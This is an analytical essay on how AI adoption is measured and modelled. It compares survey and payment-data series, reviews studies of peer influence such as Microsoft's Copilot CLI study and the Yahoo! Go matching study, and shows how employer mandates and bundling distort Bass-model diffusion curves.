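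The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share of businesses answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, 24.2% in the next and 25.0% in the one after that, which Fortune reported in December as a quarter of US businesses. At the summer's pace, the share would have reached about 25.4%. The shortfall may be noise, since the share fell by 1.4 points in February with no change of wording. But *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that "do not know" answers rose to 13.9%, and some of these may have come from managers confused by the new name. Nobody has established the cause.

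Changing the answer options can also make adoption appear to fall. Gallup used to ask employees whether their organisation had adopted AI, with only yes and no as options. The share saying yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. Gallup then added "don't know", and in August 37% said yes and 23% said they didn't know. Among those who gave a definite answer, 48% said yes, so adoption had probably continued to rise.

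### Firms that pay for AI

Payment records avoid the problem of how survey questions are worded, because a firm either paid an AI company in a given month or didn't. Ramp issues corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 US businesses, and its AI Index reports the share of them that pay for AI models, platforms or tools. The index held flat at 45% in November 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) considered whether the AI bubble was popping but didn't conclude that it was. By March 2026 the share had reached 50.4%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), and TechInformed gives 56% for July.

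The March report compares the 50.4% with the Census Bureau's 18.9%. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) interprets Ramp's index as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. That is almost certainly wrong, because Ramp's customers include many technology and finance firms. Epoch AI reweighted the data to match the mix of US industries before fitting a sigmoid to them, but still suspected that firms that choose Ramp are early adopters in general.

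The index also misses free tools and AI built into other software, as FRED Blog points out, and presumably anything a firm buys through another bank. An employer whose staff all use free chatbots counts as a non-adopter until it buys one subscription, and then counts as an adopter even though nobody's work has changed.

A single supplier's adoption curve can differ from the curve for AI overall. OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off, while Anthropic's growth accelerated in early 2026 until it overtook OpenAI. The overall share kept rising while OpenAI's was flat, so OpenAI's curve alone would have wrongly suggested that AI adoption had reached a ceiling. Ramp changed how it tracks both suppliers in 2026, so their shares before and after the change aren't comparable. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports 39.5% for OpenAI under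 the new method, against 34.8% under the old one the previous November.

Ramp now focuses on how much firms spend on AI, because it says the share using it is "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own figure of 56% doesn't support that claim, but spending does show differences between firms that a yes-or-no measure misses. The median firm spends about $12 per employee each month, and the top 1% about $7,400. Changes in spending are harder to interpret because the price also changes. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price of processing a million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, fell by 41% from its peak in March 2026. A firm that used 50% more AI at the lower price would have spent less than before.

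### The same months side by side

Most of these series have a value for late 2025 and another for the first half of 2026.

| What counts as adoption | Who is counted | Late 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI for any purpose | Adults 18–64 | 55.9% | 61.8% | 10% |
| Uses generative AI for work | Employed adults 18–64 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 11% |
| Uses AI at work a few times a year or more | Employees 18 and over | 46% | 52% | 13% |
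| Uses AI at work a few times a week or more | Employees 18 and over | about 25% | 30% | about 20% |
| Uses AI at work daily | Employees 18 and over | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| Used AI in the last two weeks | Businesses with employees | 17.3% | 20.6% | 19% |
| Pays for AI | Ramp's customers | 45% | 50.4% (March) | 12% |

Among individuals alone, estimates of the share using AI in late 2025 range from 12% to 56%. The series with the lowest shares grew fastest in percentage terms, but the order is nearly reversed in percentage points, because daily use gained only three points while occasional use gained six. Journalists could accurately report that AI use at work grew by 11% or by 25% in half a year, depending on the series.

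Surveys of firms differ even more, because some count each firm once and others weight it by its number of employees. Suppose a town has nine firms of ten people and one firm of 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and a fifth of its staff work with it. A survey that counts each firm once would find 10% adoption, one that weights firms by headcount would find 91%, and a survey of workers would find 18%.

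This explains much of the variation in national figures for the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms, the Real-Time Population Survey's 41% of workers, and an estimate from an executive survey that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that uses AI. The executive survey was part of an international study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The threshold for answering yes was probably low, since the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen also suggests that respondents may know different things about their firm, or may want to sound up to date.

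### Who is missing

The Real-Time Population Survey leaves out everyone under 18 and over 64. Teenagers are probably heavy users, but older people are not. Epoch AI found that only 34% of those aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week. Gallup includes older employees but leaves out the self-employed, and the Census Bureau leaves out businesses with no staff. Blue Rose weights its figures to match registered voters, which excludes non-citizens. People who rarely go online are hard to reach in any web survey and are also unlikely to use chatbots.

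These gaps, like duplicate accounts in OpenAI's counts, distort a curve's shape mainly when they grow or shrink. If Ramp signed up many construction firms, which pay for AI less often than most, its index would rise more slowly even if existing customers behaved as before. If managers who use AI became more willing to answer the voluntary Census survey, its series would rise faster.

A larger official survey may provide a benchmark. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to start asking people in January 2027 about their AI use and how much time they spend on it, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*.

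### Where the shapes agree and conflict

Every series that runs into 2026 rose that year, and none shows a clear ceiling. But both surveys of workers show that growth in the number of people who use AI at work at all has slowed a little. In the Real-Time Population Survey, quarterly gains fell from 3.4 points at the end of 2025 to 2.7 and then 1.8. In Gallup's surveys, they fell from four points to two and then one.

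Firms show the opposite pattern, with faster growth in each twelve-week period of 2026. Both trends can be real, since many workers were already using AI that their employers hadn't provided, and firms may now be catching up with their staff. Part of the difference could also come from how far adoption has progressed, since a series at 20% has more room to accelerate than one at 50%.

The sources disagree most about the second half of 2025. AI use among large firms dipped in the Census data that summer, Ramp's index stalled in November, Blue Rose's figures barely moved, and Gallup's widest measure gained only one point in the last quarter. But in that same quarter, the share of people using AI for work in the Real-Time Population Survey had its largest gain so far. The pause was probably either small or confined to some groups, and by the following spring every series with new data had moved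 past it.

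## Evidence that people adopt AI tools from one another

User counts and surveys don't record who works with whom, so they can't show whether one person's use led to another's. Microsoft, however, knows whose code its engineers review and whom they report to.

### Who tried Copilot CLI at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of engineers in all. To learn who adopts the coding agent Copilot CLI, they tracked engineers who could use it but hadn't opened it before January 5, 2026, until April 29. They excluded anyone with a current or past licence for the rival tool Claude Code, and two large divisions with broad access to it, because those engineers faced a different choice.

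Their weekly hazard model estimates the chance that an engineer who hasn't yet tried the tool will try it in a given week. The data contain one row per engineer per week. An engineer who first opened Copilot CLI in week 6 has five rows marked "no" and one marked "yes", then drops out of the data. An engineer who never opened it has a "no" for every week. The model treats the logarithm of the odds of a "yes" as a sum of separate effects, including the calendar week, the engineer's division, career stage, years at the company, earlier coding activity, earlier use of Copilot in a code editor, and what coworkers had done in the previous 14 days.

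A news story or product launch raises everyone's chances of adopting a tool in the same week, so the model includes an effect for each week. It then compares engineers in the same week and division whose coworkers behaved differently. A similar comparison among the tetracycline doctors found little sign of influence, but the one at Microsoft found a strong association.

The study measures exposure to coworkers in three ways. Code-review partners are people who had exchanged at least three reviews with the engineer before the rollout, so use of the tool couldn't have created the tie. The wider reporting group is everyone under the same manager's manager. The third measure is whether the engineer's direct manager used the tool. Continued use again means activity on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The table compares each group with engineers who had no such exposure or activity.

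| Engineer's situation | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of code-review partners used it | +54% | rose similarly |
| More than a quarter of the wider reporting group used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days before the rollout | +83% | between −12% and −15% |

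The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 75% chance has odds of 3. A rise of 216% multiplies the odds by 3.16. If engineers without exposure had a 2% chance of trying the tool each week, exposed engineers would have a chance of about 6%. At those rates, 28% of the unexposed engineers and 63% of the exposed engineers would try it within 16 weeks.

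Odds and probabilities rise by nearly the same factor when an event is rare, as a first use in any one week probably is, but probabilities rise by a smaller factor when it is common. If half of the unexposed adopters kept using the tool, a 66% rise in odds would mean that 62% of exposed adopters did, about a quarter more.

The effects multiply in this model, so an engineer at the top level on all three coworker measures would have odds of first use about nine times those of an engineer with no exposure. Seniority mattered much less. The most junior engineers had odds 13% lower than mid-level ones, and years at the company made almost no difference.

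### Why coworkers might adopt together anyway

Based on these results, Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, describes coworkers' AI habits as contagious. Murphy-Hill and colleagues are more careful, writing that they can't tell whether coworkers influence one another or are just similar, and that a manager's use may come with an explicit or implied instruction to use the tool.

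The table gives some reason to take the worry about instructions seriously. If engineers mainly copied what they saw, the people who review their code should influence them most. Yet the strongest association is with the wider reporting group, which may include many people an engineer rarely works with. That group shares a senior manager who may have encouraged everyone at once, and the model controls only for broad divisions. But the measure for reviewers is crude. An engineer with four review partners reaches the top level as soon as one of them opens the tool, and this noise would make reviewers' influence look weaker than it is.

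Employers also affect adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and company investments such as training and in-house models increased it. Because coworkers receive the same encouragement, they would tend to start together even if they never discussed chatbots. But employers don't account for all adoption. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found evidence that workers at US firms sometimes use AI even when the firm hasn't adopted it.

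Jobs have a similar effect. *From Exposure to Adoption*, a 2026 study of European workplaces, found that people are more likely to use generative AI if their occupation is well suited to it. The association shrank by a third after the study allowed for workers' skills and computer use, and by half after it also allowed for features of their employer and industry. Colleagues tend to share all of these traits, which could be enough to make them adopt together.

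In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and groups that used it more gave higher estimates. Students may use AI because they think everyone does, or users may notice other users more easily. The study does not establish the direction of influence.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that without strong assumptions, observational network data can't establish whether people influence their contacts or simply resemble them. But researchers can narrow the range of possible answers by comparing people who are alike in every way they can measure.

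### Matching people who are alike

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a phone service with personalised news that launched in July 2007. They had five months of daily adoption records and a network of 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They also had data on 46 characteristics of each user and their network, including location, type of phone and the kinds of pages they read.

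In the raw data, adoption looked strongly contagious. The share of contacts who had adopted was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were shuffled at random.

Aral and colleagues then used each user's characteristics to estimate the probability that the user had a friend who had adopted. They paired each user who had such a friend with one who didn't but was about equally likely to have one, discarded pairs whose probabilities differed too much, and compared adoption in the two groups. If 200 users with an adopter friend adopted and 100 of their matches did, about 100 of the 200 would probably have adopted anyway, and influence could explain at most the other 100.

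In the first two weeks, users with a friend who had adopted were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as the users matched to them. Over the whole period, influence could account for at most 49.8% of adoption among people with such a friend. The share among all adopters must be lower, because some had no friend who had adopted before them.

The estimate is an upper bound because matching removes only the similarity that the researchers measured or that correlates with what they measured. If two friends adopted the service after seeing the same advertisement, it could still look as if one had persuaded the other. The service also didn't help friends communicate, and influence might be stronger for a product that does.

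Similarity distorted the raw comparison most in the early weeks, when adopters were unusually alike. An analyst studying a new AI tool would face the same problem early on, when forecasts are most in demand. In the raw data, each additional friend who had adopted also appeared to add more influence than the one before, as if people had social thresholds. After matching, each additional friend added the same amount or less. Similarity between friends can therefore mimic one of the patterns that Young's tests look for.

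Nobody appears to have matched Microsoft's engineers in this way. The Microsoft model controls for coding activity, seniority and earlier use of Copilot, so similarity probably inflates its estimates less than it inflated Yahoo's ninefold figure. But the model doesn't include what each engineer was working on, which may matter a great deal to whether they adopt a coding agent.

### Networks of firms

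Links between company websites form a publicly visible network of firms. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, collected text from over 1.1 million company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2022. They trained a language model to recognise paragraphs that showed real knowledge of AI, and mapped the links among 380,805 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter only if it presented AI as a core part of its products or processes.

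Dahlke and colleagues found patterns consistent with AI spreading between firms like an epidemic. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI if many others in their region or industry produced AI knowledge, if they had direct links to firms with deep AI knowledge, and if they were well connected within the network of such firms. Direct links seemed to matter even over long distances. The adopters formed a rather closed group, which the researchers expect to slow the spread of AI to other firms. In such a network, an adoption curve could flatten once the group is saturated, long before most firms have adopted AI.

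These are associations from a single year, so they can't show whether the links or the adoption came first. A firm that sells AI will attract links from other AI firms, which would produce the same pattern even if no firm influenced another. The definition of an adopter also covers firms that build their business around AI, and would miss an ordinary office whose staff use ChatGPT. A survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms had similar findings, but it covered 2019 and 2020, before the chatbot boom.

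### Experiments on parents

An experiment avoids these problems if it randomly assigns what people learn about others, so that this doesn't depend on friendships or a shared employer. Changing how many of someone's friends use AI is difficult, so researchers have mostly changed what people believe about others' use.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, ran two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers. They asked how much the parents would pay for a $60, three-month premium AI subscription for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI tools. One in every 100 participants received the subscription if their figure was higher than a randomly drawn sum, and received that sum otherwise. Under this rule, parents do best by stating what the subscription is worth to them.

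Parents' average willingness to pay for the subscription rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in peer use. Between the 20% and 80% scenarios, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%. The average was probably still below $30 at 80%, so the experiment doesn't show how many parents would have bought the subscription at its normal price.

In the main experiment, some parents also learned of a field experiment in which students scored nearly 20% lower on a maths test after using AI without restrictions. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects, but their willingness to pay hardly changed. Among them, 57% said they would prefer that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. Many parents seem to want AI for their own child because other children have it, even though they would rather nobody did.

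Parents might also conclude from other families' choices that AI is useful. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a later experiment in which they told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did, using figures from earlier surveys. The two groups did not differ significantly in their view of the product's quality or their support for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that social pressure, rather than learning from others, drove the increase in demand.

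A weakness of the two main experiments is that each parent gave figures for all four scenarios together, which may have suggested that the figures should rise with peer use. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that support for a ban barely changed with peer use, so parents weren't simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the parents who answered that question each saw only one level of peer use, so their answers aren't directly comparable with the figures from the main experiments. About half of the people recruited also failed a question about the payment rule and had to leave, and those who remained may not be typical parents.

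If social pressure drives adoption, the adoption curve can speed up without anyone recommending the tool. This is closer to Young's threshold model than to contagion, because parents respond to how many others use AI rather than to contact with any one user. The Bass model's q would combine the effects of social pressure and contagion.

### Experiments on firms

Companies also watch one another. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, added an experiment to a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. First, 3,316 firms in 12 countries estimated the share of similar firms that had invested in AI. On average, they underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points. A random half then learned the true figures for their own country and for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy.

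Firms that received the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. The increase was concentrated among firms that had underestimated their competitors most. For each extra percentage point in the share of domestic firms they expected to invest in AI, firms raised their own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. The 0.57 relates a share of firms to a share of one firm's budget, so it is not a rate of contagion.

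Domestic firms may matter more because they are closer competitors, or because their choices are better evidence of what works in the same market. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response where the domestic market was not dominated by a few firms, which supports the competition explanation. If firms respond mainly to others in their own country, AI may spread in separate national waves, and the combined adoption curve could look different from any single country's.

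An earlier experiment had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave Italian firms accurate figures on how many competitors used AI or robots. The information raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the survey of about 3,000 firms couldn't rule out a modest one. The studies measured different things, since a firm that already uses AI can plan to spend more on it, as in the European study, but can't adopt it for the first time.

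Both experiments recorded plans, which firms don't always carry out. Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* followed German firms for a year to see what they did. According to the trial's registration, Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), one group learned in June 2024 about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another learned how many firms in its industry used AI. The information made firms more optimistic about AI's productivity. A year later, AI adoption was more likely where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This suggests that learning influenced adoption more than rivalry did, and part of the learning came from research rather than from other firms.

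### How much of the spread is word of mouth

None of these studies measures the share of AI adoption that comes from word of mouth. The experiments show that other people's use can raise demand, but they changed beliefs about how many people use AI and didn't test whether one user persuades another. The network studies use data on real contacts but can't fully separate influence from similarity between contacts or instructions to use the tools.

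By a rough calculation from the Microsoft figures, about two-thirds (1 − 1/3.16) of first uses in the most exposed groups wouldn't have happened in the week they did if influence explained the whole association with the wider reporting group. The same calculation gives 45% for engineers whose manager used the tool and 35% for those whose reviewers did. Some of these engineers would have tried the tool later anyway. The shares would be lower for less exposed engineers, and lower still if shared projects or bosses explain some of the association.

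These results and the 49.8% ceiling for Yahoo! Go suggest that word of mouth explains less than half of first use, though this is a guess that relies on data from a 2007 phone service. The textbook Bass averages attribute 79% of adoption to word of mouth, so an analyst who takes a typical fitted q at face value is probably overstating how many new users a tool's current users will bring in.

People can also start using AI after experiencing it directly. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers randomly assigned scientists to receive AI-written feedback. Over the next twelve months, the scientists' measured adoption of language models was 5.29% higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect was small, but it did not depend on a colleague's example.

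### Trying a tool and keeping it

At Microsoft, peer use predicted both trying Copilot CLI and continuing to use it, but the association with continued use was generally weaker. With the invented starting points used earlier, engineers exposed to peer use would be three times as likely to try the tool each week, and those who tried it would be a quarter more likely to stay. Most of the resulting difference in active users would come from more engineers trying the tool.

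Coding activity predicted first use and continued use about equally. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that continued use depends more on what engineers do than on who they are, and seniority and years of service predicted little. But peers still had a larger association with continued use (66% higher odds) than coding activity did (31%), which suggests that social influence continues after the first try.

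Engineers who had already used Copilot in a code editor had up to 83% higher odds of trying the command-line tool, but lower odds of continuing to use it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to return to. Selection could also explain the lower odds of continuing, because someone who opens a command-line agent without ever having used an AI tool probably has a specific job for it, while a regular Copilot user may just be curious. Similarly, engineers who tried the tool when none of their coworkers had may have been unusually keen, which would make peers look less important for continued use than they are.

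The study defines continued use over only two weeks. In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period, using six months of browsing records from thousands of people after ChatGPT's launch. They fitted a model in which people learn from each use how useful the chatbot is to them, then decide whether to use it again. Younger people and those with a background in information technology learned faster. People with less education gained more from each use but took longer to realise it.

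In simulations by Ma and colleagues, some people stopped using ChatGPT after a disappointing start, so they never had the experiences that would have changed their minds. Ma and colleagues call this a "belief trap". Training that gave people more practice reduced the problem. The model assumes that people learn in this way, so the trap is more a consequence of the model than an observed event. But it shows how a tool could spread quickly by word of mouth and still lose many users who would have benefited from it, a loss that would not appear in the curve of cumulative adopters.

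## How employer mandates and bundling shape the curve

Colleagues who start using an AI tool in the same month may be copying one another, or their chief executive may have told them all to use it. A company can also build an assistant into software that people open every day, so that they use it without looking for it. Neither mandates nor bundling depends on how many people already use the tool, and each should affect the adoption curve in its own way. These effects are fairly clear in one organisation's records but can disappear in national totals.

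### Steps, concave rises and jumps

Employees usually take time to comply with an order to use a tool, so the adoption curve rises gradually. It would make a single step only if everyone complied on the first day. Suppose an order covers 500 employees, and each week 30% of those who haven't yet complied do so. The tool gains 150 users in the first week, 105 in the second and about 74 in the third, and the total rises along a concave curve towards 500. This is Young's inertia model, starting on the date of the order. The ceiling is the number of people the order covers, or the number of seats (individual licences) if the employer has bought fewer.

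American employment law produced a curve of this kind. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* (Rossman, Chiu and Mol, 2006) reports that very few firms had an officer for equal employment or affirmative action in 1967. The number rose sharply after the federal government changed its policy in 1968 and 1972, then grew more and more slowly.

A deadline can change the shape of an adoption curve. If staff have until the end of June to complete a first task with an AI assistant, many will leave it until the last week. New adoption then speeds up as the deadline approaches, like the first half of an S-curve, and stops abruptly when it passes, whereas adoption through word of mouth would slow gradually.

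When an AI feature is bundled into an existing product, its user count jumps, but it can't exceed the number of people who use that product. Suppose an email program with 10 million monthly users adds an AI button, and each month 20% of those who haven't yet clicked it do so. The button has 2 million cumulative users after one month, 3.6 million after two and 4.9 million after three. If the program instead uses AI to summarise every message automatically, the company can count nearly all 10 million as users in the first month. After that, the count can grow only as fast as the email program does. If an AI feature's user count jumps and then grows in step with its host's, the feature has probably gained few users of its own.

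### Scattered orders add up to an S-curve

These shapes disappear when an analyst combines data from many organisations that acted on different dates. Suppose 1,000 firms each have 100 employees. Ten firms order their staff to use an AI assistant in the first quarter, 40 do so in the second, and 100, 200, 300, 200, 100, 40 and 10 do so in the quarters that follow. Each quarter, half of the employees who have been ordered to use the assistant but haven't started yet begin using it, and nobody influences a colleague.

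| Quarter | Staff newly under an order (thousands) | New adopters (thousands) | Total adopters (thousands) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 20 | 13.1 | 21.9 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 30 | 21.5 | 43.5 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 20 | 20.8 | 64.2 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 10 | 15.4 | 79.6 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 4 | 9.7 | 89.3 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.3 | 94.7 | 0.75 |
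| 10 | 0 | 2.7 | 97.3 | 0.72 |

Total adoption follows a smooth S-curve, although every firm's own curve is concave. It also passes Young's test for contagion, because the change in log-odds falls every quarter. New adoptions peak before half the staff have adopted, as in a Bass curve. An ordinary least squares fit of the Bass model accounts for 88% of the variation in new adopters and gives p = 0.039 and q = 0.83 per quarter. An analyst taking those values literally would attribute about 85% of the adoption to word of mouth.

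The coefficient q measures only how closely the orders cluster in time. If the firms had spread them over twice as many quarters, q would have been roughly half as large.

Word of mouth could still matter among managers, who may issue orders because other managers have. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) describes a similar pattern in American city governments that replaced political patronage with civil service rules. Cities adopted the reform along a concave curve where the state required it, and along an S-curve where the state did nothing, because there they copied one another. If chief executives copy one another's AI directives, the S-curve in the table does reflect contagion, but among about 1,000 executives rather than 100,000 employees.

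### Adding outside events to the Bass model

The ordinary Bass model treats external influence as constant, so it has no place for an order that arrives on a particular day. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, extended it to include price and advertising. Their generalised Bass model multiplies the hazard rate by a term x(t):

F′/(1 − F) = (p + qF) x(t).

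In normal times x(t) is 1. It rises above 1 when something outside the model speeds up adoption and falls towards 0 when something slows it. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, lists marketing, incentives, price changes and policy measures among the events that x(t) can represent.

If x(t) is constant at c, the equation is an ordinary Bass model with coefficients cp and cq. Steady advertising therefore only scales the two coefficients, which helps explain why the original model often fits well without advertising data. It also means that a q estimated during a steady campaign partly reflects the campaign's effect.

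The solution is the ordinary Bass curve with time running at speed x(t). With the textbook values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, adoption would be 15% after three years and 23% after four. If a campaign doubles x(t) during the fourth year, that year counts as two and adoption reaches 33%, the level otherwise reached after five years. The curve then stays one year ahead. As Callau-Boix and colleagues point out, x(t) speeds up or slows down adoption without changing its final level.

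This makes the model a poor description of many employer mandates, which bring in people who would never have used the tool. Multiplication causes another problem. An order that gets half of the remaining staff to adopt within a month corresponds to a hazard rate of 8.3 a year. With the textbook values, the normal hazard rate is 0.03 at launch and 0.22 once half the staff have adopted. To represent the same order, x(t) would have to be about 277 in the first case and 38 in the second. It is more sensible to add the order's effect to the hazard rate:

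F′ = [p + qF + r(t)](1 − F),

where r(t) is zero except while the order is pushing people to adopt.

We can roughly estimate the effect of an employer's push on adoption from the Chinese medical-device company that set a monthly target of 200 queries. The hazard rates below assume that nobody influenced anybody else and that the pool of potential users stayed the same.

| Period | Share who had ever used the assistant, at the end | Hazard rate per month |
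|---|---|---|
| March 2025, before the order | 14.8% | 0.16 |
| April 2025, first month of the order | 46% | 0.46 |
| May and June 2025 | 59.1% | 0.14 |

The order almost tripled the rate at which non-users tried the assistant, but only for one month. The rate then returned to about its March level, even though the target and the fines were still in force. A launch attracts the most eager people first, so without the order the April rate would probably have been lower than March's. The order's effect was therefore probably larger than the increase from March to April.

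Solar panels provide a much longer record of outside pushes. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentives?* (Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues, 2019) fits the generalised Bass model to yearly data from 26 countries between 1992 and 2016. In the paper, x(t), the term for outside influence, can take three shapes: a constant boost between two dates, a sudden boost that fades, and a boost that builds gradually before fading. For AI tools, a fixed-term licence might resemble the first shape, an executive's order the second and a training programme the third.

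In almost every country, most of the growth in solar panel adoption came from large shocks between 2007 and 2016, which Bunea and colleagues tentatively link to government incentives. Stronger shocks tended to fade faster, and in some countries few people installed panels after the incentives ended. An earlier study with data up to 2006 had concluded that the markets in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were already mature, but all three then grew dramatically. A forecaster could make the same mistake with an AI tool shortly before employers start to require it.

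### Testing for a break or a staggered rollout

Bunea and colleagues fitted a Bass model, then added shocks one at a time. They kept a shock if it accounted for at least half of the variation that the previous model had left unexplained. For example, they would keep a shock that raised R² from 0.980 to 0.992, because it would account for 0.012 of the unexplained 0.020, or 60%.

This rule guards against adding many small shocks, but each shock has three adjustable values and the researcher chooses where to look after seeing the curve, so almost any bump will pass. Bunea and colleagues also left out shocks from the last two years of data, because three values can't be estimated reliably from so few observations. An analyst studying an AI mandate can instead take the date from the memo in advance, estimate the change in the hazard rate on that day, and repeat the calculation for dates on which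 nothing happened. If many of those dates show an equally large change, the mandate's apparent effect is probably noise.

Callau-Boix and colleagues estimate x(t) for each period by dividing the actual number of new solar installations by the number that a fitted logistic curve predicts at that level of adoption. Public concern, which they measured by Google searches for the price of electricity and for Spain's "sun tax", was more strongly associated with x(t) than subsidies or tax rules were. But people already thinking of buying panels are likely to search for both, so the searches may partly reflect adoption rather than cause it. The estimate of x(t) also includes any error in the fitted curve, such as a wrong ceiling.

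A staggered rollout allows a better test. Suppose a firm orders its London office to use an AI tool in April and its Leeds office to do so in July. Between March and May, use rises from 20% to 60% in London and from 18% to 22% in Leeds. Use in London would have risen by about 4 points without the order, as it did in Leeds, so the order accounts for about 36 of London's 40 points. If use in Leeds then jumps in July, the evidence that the orders caused the increases is much stronger, because a news story or a new model would have affected both offices in the same month. London is a poor comparison for Leeds in July, since London staff may still be responding to the April order.

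The test fails if headquarters started with the office that was keenest on AI, or if Leeds staff heard about the coming order and began using AI early. Plotting each office's adoption by months before and after its own order helps with both problems. A rise that begins before the order suggests that something else was already increasing adoption.

### Bribes and playlists

Researchers studying pop radio have tried to detect central direction from adoption curves alone. Rossman, Chiu and Mol had unusually good evidence for checking their results. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, had subpoenaed record companies' files and found that the companies gave radio stations money or gifts for playing particular songs, a practice known as payola. The usual bribe was a prize worth a few hundred dollars for a station's listener contest.

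Rossman and colleagues compared the 150 songs identified in the files with 384 songs that had ranked just above or below them in the charts. They recorded the date each station first played each song, and expected the songs in the files to have the more concave curves.

A single model, fitted to all 534 songs, had separate word-of-mouth and external coefficients for songs in the files. The word-of-mouth coefficient for those songs was less than a quarter of that for the comparison songs, while the external coefficient was almost the same. The main sign of bribery was therefore a lack of acceleration. Fourteen songs gained all their stations in under three weeks, making their adoption curves nearly steps, and all fourteen were in the files.

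The method is weaker at detecting bribery for a single song. The model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in weekly additions. When Rossman and colleagues fitted the model to each song separately and then compared the coefficients, being in the files made no significant difference to either kind of influence. They recommend testing at least five songs from a company together. Some comparison songs may have benefited from undocumented bribes, which would make the two groups look more alike.

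Rossman later gave a reason why a concave curve need not mean that anyone is directing adoption. People adopt familiar kinds of things quickly because they can judge them for themselves, but they watch others before trying something unfamiliar. Farmers in northeast Kansas already knew hybrid corn, and they planted 27% of their sorghum land with hybrid sorghum in its first season. Farmers in the southwest of the state had more to gain from it but lacked that experience, and they adopted it slowly.

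In Rossman's simulation, each new product becomes more appealing as similar products accumulate. Adoption of the first product in a category follows a slow S-curve, but by the sixtieth product the curve is fully concave. The shape changes after about 30 or 40 products, though that number depends on an arbitrary setting.

ChatGPT was unfamiliar to most people in 2022, but an office worker who gets a new AI assistant in 2026 has probably used several like it. Her firm's adoption curve could therefore be concave even without a mandate or bundling. The radio study suggests testing whether mandates change the shape by comparing curves from firms with documented mandates and similar firms without them.

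### Directives and bulk licences

Employers now issue many directives to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that "reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation". The software engineer Kent Beck doubts that such orders work, because people adopt new tools when they see others like them succeed. He argues that staff who are afraid of looking as if they don't use AI will make sure they appear to use it.

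The results of the Chinese company's mandate support only half of this claim. Many employees tried the assistant, but nearly a third of the queries were padding.

Other employers apply pressure through performance reviews. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that companies are adding AI use to year-end reviews and that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its staff on AI. Many firms hold these reviews at about the same time, so their effects would be concentrated, unlike those of the orders in the table. They could produce a bump in national figures every autumn, which an analyst might mistake for the effect of a product launch.

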